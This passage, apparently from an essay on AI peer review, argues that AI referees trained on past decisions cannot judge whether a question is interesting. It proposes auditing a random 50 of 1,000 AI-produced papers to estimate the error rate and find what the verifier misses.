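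An AI referee that learned from past decisions also cannot settle whether a question is interesting. It can estimate whether a journal would have published something similar, which helps an author choose where to submit. But journals have also rejected good ideas and published dull ones, and past decisions are least useful for judging truly new ideas.

Researchers could find out how far to trust the AI counts by auditing a random 50 of the 1,000 APE papers as thoroughly as Strauss audited Hall's. They could then estimate the share of APE papers with severe errors to within about ten percentage points, and they would learn which errors the verifier tends to miss.
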